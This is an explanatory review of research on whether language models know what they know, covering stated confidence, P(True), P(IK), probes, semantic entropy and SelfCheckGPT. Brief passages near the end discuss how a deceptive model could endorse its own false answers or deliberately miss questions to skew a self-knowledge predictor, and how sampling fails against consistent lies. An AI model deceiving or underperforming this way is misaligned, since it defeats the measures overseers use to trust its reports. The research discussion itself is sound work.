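Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, returned to fixed labels, with a better source for them. He had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and turned the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence label between 5% and 95%. Lin and colleagues had based their labels on how often GPT-3 succeeded on a type of question. Before the training, Gemma gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of test questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations reached as much as 0.837, so the model held information about its accuracy that was missing from its stated confidence.

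Cacioli registered his plan and his criteria for success in advance. The plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. The plan failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and by his own rules he had to stop. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all of those with low-confidence labels, so the model trained almost entirely on labels of 95% and learned to write 95%.

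He then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an analysis he labels exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the uncertainty in the model's first output token. A control trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the model had learned something from the labels. Its confidence was useful for discrimination but poorly calibrated. It almost always gave 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Most of the training labels were also extreme, because Gemma got 85% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time.

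Accuracy on trivia again fell by about 7.5 points, so the training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence. Accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, rose from 54% to 77%, a suspiciously large gain from training on trivia. Cacioli lists a change in the format of the model's answers as one possible cause. He used one model and one random seed, and says the positive result needs replication.

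## Judging one's own answers and knowledge

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write down its confidence. At about the same time, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model about its own answer and measured the probability it assigned to each possible reply. They used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, to check whether larger models judged themselves better. All but one quick experiment used pretrained models rather than assistants.

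"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" measures two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, predicted before it proposes any answer. A model estimating P(True) grades a claim about the world, such as that George Washington was the first US president. P(IK) is closer to what the safety researchers wanted models to report, because it concerns the model itself, such as whether it knows who the first president was.

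### Lettered options and "none of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues started with ordinary multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed all the options by letter, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on BIG Bench, a large, varied collection of tasks. They were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test that was difficult for the models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included five worked examples.

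Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Across the BIG Bench tasks, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between the models' accuracy and their calibration.

A model can choose from a list just by comparing the options with each other. To test whether it could judge each option separately, the researchers replaced the last one with "none of the above". In their example, a question about the first US president offers Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, and "none of the above" replaces Michael Jackson. This should not make the question harder, but accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help.

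So they dropped the list and asked the model whether a single proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. They built a test from the BIG Bench questions, using the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question. The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on this test, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

In the quick experiment on a post-trained assistant, a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration. A developer could fit such a temperature once and use it elsewhere, but the result shows only that the assistant's probabilities could be recalibrated. The researchers did not test whether a post-trained model could judge its own answers or predict which questions it could answer.

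### P(True)

To compute P(True), the researchers had the model answer an open-ended question, sampling at temperature 1. They then showed it the question with its own answer labelled as a proposed answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". They did this for TriviaQA (trivia questions), arithmetic, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), GSM8k (school maths word problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

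Models judged their own answers less well than options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may just be overconfident about them. A language model also has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote a given text. With a general prompt containing six worked examples, the largest model's P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated. For example, P(True) was above 50% for almost all the model's arithmetic answers.

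Giving the model 20 worked examples from the same task fixed much of this. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. This may be because examples with verdicts show the model roughly how often answers to such questions are right, which helps it set its general level of confidence but does little to help it judge any particular answer.

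Showing the model more of its own answers also helped. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked whether one of them was right. When the question was who the third US president was, the list had Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model had to judge James Monroe. The list significantly improved results on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, where answers are short, but helped less with maths word problems and code. It shows the model how much its answers vary, and a model that keeps giving different answers is probably guessing.

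Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. The researchers conclude that the ability to check answers improves faster with scale than the ability to produce them. The comparison between sizes needs some care, though, because the small models got nearly everything wrong on the harder tasks and so could get a good Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

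They also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. So P(True) depends heavily on how well the model grades answers, and a model can grade an answer well without having written it.

### P(True) as a baseline

P(True) quickly became a standard method. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) list it among methods that need only one generated answer, and cite Kadavath and colleagues for the popular approach of asking a model whether its own free-form answer is correct. They also note that P(True) requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. Researchers still use the name in October 2026, for example in *Disentangling Question, Response,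 and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026).

P(True) may no longer improve with scale. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested it and several variants on GPT-4.1 and four open models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. On a rank-based measure, how well confidence tracked correctness did not depend systematically on model size. Today's small models are much more capable than those of 2022, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier trend. Confidence was generally least informative when the model compared its sampled answers and picked one, and more informative when it judged each answer separately. That fits the "none of the above" result, where models could compare options but could not tell when all of them were wrong.

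Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, were more critical. They tested LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, which were popular open models at the time, on a version of MMLU without the answer options, and had a strong language model grade the answers. Their equivalent of P(True) compares the probabilities of two words:

$$P(\mathrm{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}$$

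As the models became more accurate, the expected calibration error (ECE) of this score did not improve, and its AUROC improved only slightly. The models were given no worked examples, and Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in that setting, so the two groups disagree more about what to conclude than about the raw measurements. Kapoor and colleagues argue that one should not expect good calibration from pretraining alone, because a model trained to imitate human writing will at best reproduce how people express confidence, and most people are badly calibrated about unfamiliar subjects.

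Their solution was to train the model on its own graded answers, and they compared three ways of doing it:

- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which also adjusts the model through a small set of added weights.
- LoRA with a prompt, which puts the task to the model as a question about whether the answer is correct.

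The probe beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required adjusting the model's internal features. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The training also needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Removing it raised the average ECE across six models from 10.8% to 29.9%, while AUROC barely changed (71.6% to 70.2%).

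These scores are useful to people. In a preliminary study with 181 participants, those taking a multiple-choice test with help from Mistral relied more on its answers when a trained confidence score was high, and mostly disregarded randomly generated scores. However, the method uses one set of weights to answer and another to rate the answer, so strictly speaking the confidence comes from a modified copy of the model that answered. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that does both.

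### P(IK)

P(IK) has to be estimated from the question alone, because there is no answer to grade. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1 and counted the correct answers. They then added a "value head", an extra output that produces a single probability instead of a next word, and fine-tuned the whole model with it to predict how often the model would answer correctly.

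The training labels were simple. If the model answered a question correctly 20 times out of 30, the training set contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". For k correct answers out of 30, the training loss on the predicted probability p is

$$L(p) = -\bigl[k \log p + (30-k)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = k/30, so the best prediction for this question is 67%. The labels are all yes or no, but together they act as a soft label equal to the model's success rate.

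A success rate is not quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the GPT-3 study, gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, and would get a high P(IK) without knowing what a composite number is.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. Applying it to other kinds of question was a harder test. The table compares the 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia with the same model trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems. Higher AUROC and lower Brier scores are better.

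| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only version separated the arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't better than it did for trivia, perhaps because the difficulty of a sum is easy to see from the numbers. On LAMBADA it was not much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.606. It gave uniformly low probabilities on these passages, so its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% to everything. Training on LAMBADA as well raised the AUROC to 0.853. Transfer from trivia generally improved with model size,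 but calibration on new tasks was often poor, usually because the model was underconfident. On the maths word problems, training on four tasks made the model overconfident instead.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without added context. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, and this rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Adding relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across trivia questions. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

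Hints to maths problems had a similar effect, with P(IK) generally rising as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution. It was lower for hints that led to a wrong answer, though these partly fooled the model, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Because the question was the same each time, this is some of the best evidence in the paper that P(IK) tracks more than the question's subject. The model doesn't need to introspect to produce this result, because a reader could also tell that the article about Idaho contains the answer.

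### A number that the model does not state

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to get P(IK) by training the model to reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. They hoped that worked examples would greatly help a model that replied in words to handle new kinds of questions. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the value head for everything else, though they thought the idea worth returning to.

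The value head produces a number for researchers, which is not part of what the model writes. A model could have a P(IK) of 18% for the rodeo question and still name a state in a confident tone, because the training does not connect the two. Lin and colleagues required an honest model to communicate its internal state in natural language. P(IK) tests a precondition for that, which is whether the network contains information about its own success that it could communicate. The researchers who trained the value head also describe recognizing what one knows as a prerequisite for honesty.

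*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) makes a related complaint about both 2022 papers, which fine-tuned models to produce a confidence score, either from an added output or in words, but did not teach them to refuse questions they could not answer.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

A classifier could do well at predicting P(IK) by learning which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A was pretrained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, while Model B was pretrained on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own P(IK) on trivia, then looked only at test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

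| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it got right itself, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 points for B. If P(IK) measured only a difficulty common to both models, both would have given higher scores to the same set of questions. So P(IK) carries some information specific to each model.

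But a gap of about 6 points is weak evidence of self-knowledge. All four averages are below 50%, so each model, on average, predicted it would probably fail on questions it in fact got right. Some of these are presumably borderline questions that a model gets right only on some attempts, which limits how large the gap could be, but a model that could judge its own knowledge well should still do better. The information could also be specific to the model without coming from any self-examination. The two models had different pretraining data, so they probably had different strong subjects, and each P(IK) classifier could have learned from its own model's results which subjects that model tends to do well on.

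Their other test deals with this objection better. They trained both models on A's results and, separately, both on B's, to see whether each model learned to predict its own results better than the other model did. On A's results, A reached an AUROC of 0.8633 and B reached 0.8631, so A had no advantage. On B's results, B reached 0.8717 and A only 0.8460. The researchers call this mixed but encouraging. The results would fit if each model had an advantage of about 0.013 in predicting itself and B were also about 0.013 better at learning to predict either model. Two models are too few to test that explanation, and an advantage of 0.013 would be small.

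Kapoor and colleagues concluded that a model's uncertainty estimates are probably not specific to that model. They trained models to judge answers from other models and found that Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Simple classifiers on sentence embeddings from a separate system with no information about the model were also competitive with probes on the model's own activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared models only on questions where the models disagreed, and found that a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

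Kapoor and colleagues use an analogy to explain the rival reading, in which a model only recognizes which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Suppose Alice speaks many languages, some of them badly, and a friend who speaks only English has a spreadsheet of how often she makes mistakes in each. The friend can recognize a language by its sound, look it up and estimate how likely Alice is to be wrong without understanding what she says. To test how well a model could do with this method, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels. The labels no longer depended on the answers shown, so the model could learn only from patterns in the questions. It did about as well as a probe, but significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Recognizing which questions tend to go wrong is therefore a large part of how models make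 these estimates, but not all of it.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the evidence that models represent difficulty. It reports that a probe can predict how hard a problem is from a model's activations, even after controlling for prompt length and topic. The probe predicted difficulty much better than the uncertainty in the model's first output token did. P(IK) training would probably pick up the same signal, since difficulty predicts success.

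*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tries to separate difficulty from knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. It studies Ouro, a model that runs its activations through the same layers several times, and reads those activations 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. When the model had not yet stated an answer, the activations predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, designed to test for difficulty, a baseline that included features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. But the activations still carried some information about which of two answers to the same question was right. Because this comparison holds difficulty constant, it is a better test of self-knowledge than comparing different questions, although the information could be about the reasoning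 the model has written so far.

The same problem affects confidence that models state in words. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with the fame of the question's subject and with whether the model had known the fact to begin with. Models mostly gave a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. For obscure subjects, models gave slightly higher ratings when they knew the fact, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. The ratings of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely than knowledge, while Claude's followed both equally. Fame is a reasonable guide to what a model knows, but anyone can judge it without access to the model.

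### Replications with open models

Anthropic's models were private and its researchers released no code for P(IK), so others have had to rebuild the test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure self-knowledge more broadly. It looked for signs of uncertainty in the responses of 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, and found that they had some self-knowledge, but much less than people have.

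The closest replication of P(IK) is by Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used a much simpler method than the value head. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, before it had written anything, and averaged them separately for questions it went on to get right and wrong. With μ for these averages and h for the activations on a new question, the score is

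$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\mathrm{true}} - \mu_{\mathrm{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\mathrm{true}} + \mu_{\mathrm{false}})$$

This method measures how far a new question lies in the direction of the questions the model got right. It doesn't change the model, so if it works, the information was already in the model. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough for robust results.

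They compared the score with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on embeddings of the question's text from a separate OpenAI system. Because it has no access to the model's activations, it directly tests the interpretation based on question difficulty. The other was to ask the model how likely it was to answer correctly. This is close to the approach that Kadavath and colleagues had dropped, but it involves no training. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models. The classifier and the activation score were both trained only on trivia.

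| Test questions | Question text only | Stated confidence | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8k | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

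On trivia, the classifier that used only the question's text did better than the activations for five of the six models, so those results alone give little reason to think that the models knew anything about themselves. On new subjects, the activations did better in nearly every case. This suggests that the text classifier had learned patterns peculiar to trivia questions, while the activations held more general information. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence of a real signal of the model's own competence. That seems plausible, but they didn't test whether another model's activations would have done just as well, the comparison that cast doubt on the 2022 results.

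None of the methods worked on maths word problems, where the P(IK) classifier trained only on trivia had also done poorly (AUROC 0.624). A problem that takes several steps can go wrong halfway through, so it may be hard to predict beforehand whether a model will solve it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead suggest that models use different internal checks for recalling facts and for reasoning about numbers.

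Stated confidence did worst on trivia, at close to chance for several models. Its one strong result was from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on arithmetic, where it reached 0.91 and beat both other methods. Mostly, though, the models' activations held information about their success that their stated confidence lacked. Some models also answered "I don't know" without being told they could. The questions they answered this way had the lowest activation scores, lower than the questions they tried and got wrong, so the activation signal seems to be connected to at least some of what the models say.

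Other work suggests that a model's internal accuracy signal and its stated confidence are largely separate. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy to be nearly at right angles to the direction behind its verbalized confidence. They could still adjust the activations to bring the stated confidence closer to the accuracy signal.

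A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct could instead be detecting whether the model judges it correct, since the two usually coincide. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases where they conflicted, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Where the conflict was strong, the probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This makes such probes less useful for catching a model's mistakes, but they may still be useful for honesty, because Lin and colleagues wanted the model to report its own judgement, whether or not that judgement is correct.

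### Limits of the 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues studied pretrained models, and warned that their methods may work less well on models given further training for a specific purpose. They also acknowledged that they had tested open-ended answers on only five datasets, which limits what they can say about trends with model size.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also points out that pretraining trains a model to imitate people, and that the paper's experiments don't distinguish the truth from what people say. People already knew the answers to all the questions, so a model that predicted what a well-informed person would say could do well on P(True). This is the same problem as with the "human simulator" in the diamond scenario, which gives the right answers on every question people can check. The most interesting cases for safety are those where an AI has learned something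 that people don't know, and these experiments don't test those cases.

The last limit is that the experiments did not address deception. P(True) depends on the model's own verdict, so a deceptive model could endorse its false answers. P(IK) depends on graded answers, which are harder to inflate, but a model that deliberately got certain questions wrong would train the value head to predict that it didn't know the answers.

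## Measuring uncertainty by sampling many answers

Kadavath and colleagues helped a model judge its answer by showing it several of its own attempts at the question. Another method measures how much the attempts disagree, without asking the model to judge them. Tian and colleagues did this by using the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the confidence. This is harder with full-sentence answers, because they can differ in wording and still agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped the answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied, and called the result semantic entropy.

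### The algorithm

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With p(c) for the probability of group c,

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

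This is zero if every answer falls into one group, and it is largest if every answer means something different.

The second step uses entailment to group the answers. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these are different answers. The context matters because "Paris" is not a statement on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means "The capital of France is Paris". The algorithm takes the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues judged entailment with DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for that task.

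Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. If each answer counts equally, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten answers were worded differently and we counted each as a distinct string, the entropy would be ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the same as for a model that named ten different cities. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

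Semantic entropy can be computed from the model's text alone if every sampled answer counts equally. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and it drops to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped as one meaning.

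Semantic entropy describes the question and not any particular answer. In the Australian example, "Canberra" and "Melbourne" both come with a score of 0.90.

### Tests on question answering

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open pretrained models, using versions with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and from CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Ordinary entropy over strings, adjusted for answer length, did only slightly worse, at 0.80 and 0.75. Counting the different meanings among the answers did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, the ten answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.9 for questions it got right.

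P(True) did far worse in these tests. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since Kuhn and colleagues had smaller models than Anthropic and could fit only 10 worked examples in the prompt instead of 20. They could not reproduce the trained P(IK) predictor because they lacked the hardware.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a larger test a year later in the *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple maths problems. They withheld the source passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. The table gives the average over all 30 combinations of model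 and dataset.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Yona and colleagues cite this 0.79 when they put existing confidence signals between 0.70 and 0.85. The lead over string entropy was much larger than in 2023, probably because the models now answered in full sentences, which leave more room for rewording than short phrases.

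Farquhar and colleagues gave P(True) the help that Kadavath and colleagues had found useful, a list of the model's sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. The classifier, which stood in for P(IK), was a logistic regression that predicted from the model's final activations whether it would answer correctly. It did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. But it was a weak substitute for P(IK), because Farquhar and colleagues trained it on at most 400 questions per dataset and left the model itself unchanged, an approach that Kapoor and colleagues found inadequate for open-ended questions. The *Nature* result therefore shows that semantic entropy outperforms a lightly trained predictor, but not that it outperforms the best one.

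P(True) seemed to improve with model size, while semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Farquhar and colleagues say P(True) might catch up in very capable, honest models on subjects they understand well, but note that good uncertainty estimates matter more in other cases.

### Confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. These answers are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly gave the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly gave G12D, though the instructions were identical.

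They exclude errors that have other causes: consistent mistakes that come from a common misconception in the training data, "lies" a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think it unhelpful to group all of these together as hallucinations, and they say their method does not guarantee factual accuracy.

The experiments couldn't separate confabulations from other errors, so the AUROCs measure how well semantic entropy predicts errors of all kinds. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must make up a large share of the errors, since semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle learn to spot any error. That argument depends on the classifier being good, and it may not have learned much from 400 training questions.

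The researchers also tested semantic entropy on longer text. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers checked 150 factual claims from these by hand, finding 45 wrong. Comparing several versions of a whole biography directly would not work, because one might start with the person's family and another with their career. Instead, they had a model write six questions that each claim might answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This separated true claims from false ones better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

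### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), at Cambridge, arrived at a similar method while addressing a more practical problem: ChatGPT gave its users text without probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* starts from the idea that if a model knows about a subject, its sampled responses will tend to contain the same facts, whereas invented facts will differ from one response to the next.

In "SelfCheckGPT" (2023), Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about individual people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some false information and 40% were entirely made up. For each article they sampled 20 more versions at temperature 1 and checked every original sentence against each version. They tried five ways of checking. In the best one, ChatGPT answers whether a version supports the sentence. The score is the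 average over all 20 versions, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 15 versions fail to support scores 0.75.

The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. A method scores higher the better it ranks the sentences it is looking for above the rest, and random guessing gets a score equal to the percentage of such sentences in the data.

| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences |
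|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Word counts across the 20 versions | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT as the checker | 93.4 | 67.1 |

So a method that saw only text beat GPT-3's own probabilities. Every method scored high in the first column because most sentences contained errors. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in articles that were partly right, random guessing scored 29.7, the average token probability 38.9 and the ChatGPT checker 53.2. Replacing the sampled versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the checker's score to 65.3. Agreement between samples is a usable substitute when no reference text is available, but checking against a reference text works better.

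### Measuring a model from outside

Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 write down its confidence and asked whether that report was sincere. This question doesn't arise with semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, because both methods calculate a score from a sample of the model's answers instead of asking the model to report on itself.

Sampling many answers doesn't rely on the model's own account of its certainty, which is often overconfident. It also needs no graded answers or training, so it avoids the weaknesses of predictors like P(IK), which often transfer badly to new kinds of question. The version that counts answers works on any system that returns text.

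In one case, the *Nature* experiment did rely on what the model wrote about itself. GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions about biographies. If more than half of its answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude from their results that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, and that the models "just don't know they know what they don't know". This fairly summarizes the gap between semantic entropy and P(True), and it agrees with the finding that activations often predict success better than stated confidence does. Semantic entropy only partly meets Lin and colleagues' goal, because they want an honest model to tell the user how uncertain it is. A model whose samples are spread across three cities carries information about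 its own uncertainty, but a chatbot can have a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats and still reply "Sydney" without qualification.

Sampling reduces the need to trust the model but does not remove it, because the samples come from the model. A system that had learned to give one false answer every time would have zero entropy. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against deception. They think combining probabilities with other models' judgements, as their method does, is a more promising way to keep up with more capable systems than relying on either alone.

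### Costs and sources of error

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Kuhn and colleagues argue that grouping the answers adds little, since DeBERTa is small and ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions. But Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the main grouping, which takes more compute. Their biography test used six questions per claim and three new answers per question, which makes 18 extra answers per claim and 2,700 for all 150 claims. SelfCheckGPT's best version checked each of 1,908 sentences against 20 samples, or about 38,000 checks in total. Four samples worked nearly as well, with the correlation with human ratings of whole articles falling only from 0.78 to 0.76.

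The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model said in one answer that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, and in two others that it did so on 1 October 1998. The algorithm put the two versions into separate groups and predicted a confabulation. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their grouping decisions by hand for each dataset and found 93% correct on trivia and about 95% on CoQA. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsense and the figure dropped to 61%.

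*SeSE* (2025) describes a more general weakness of the grouping, which recognizes only "same" and "different". It treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as no more alike than "1998" and "2005". Kernel language entropy, a method that *SeSE* uses for comparison, replaces the groups with graded similarities between answers.

Temperature also affects the entropy. If a model chooses between three one-word answers with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.83 nats. At temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.43, though the model's knowledge has not changed. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme. Temperature matters less for ranking questions by uncertainty than for setting a cut-off to reuse on another system.

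Some questions have many right answers. Asked to name a prime number below 208, a model that knows all of them could give a different one each time and reach maximum entropy without making a mistake. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, make the general point that variation among sampled answers reflects a mix of the model's lack of knowledge, ambiguity in the question and randomness in generation. They treat the usual division between these kinds of uncertainty as only approximate for open-ended questions.

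Ten samples can also miss rare meanings. A meaning with a 5% chance of appearing will be absent from ten samples about 60% of the time, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that recent work confirmed this bias in the standard estimators and proposed a correction based on the likely number of meanings. *SENECA* (2026) addresses the same problem by estimating the probability of the answers missing from a small sample.

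### Newer methods and a benchmark

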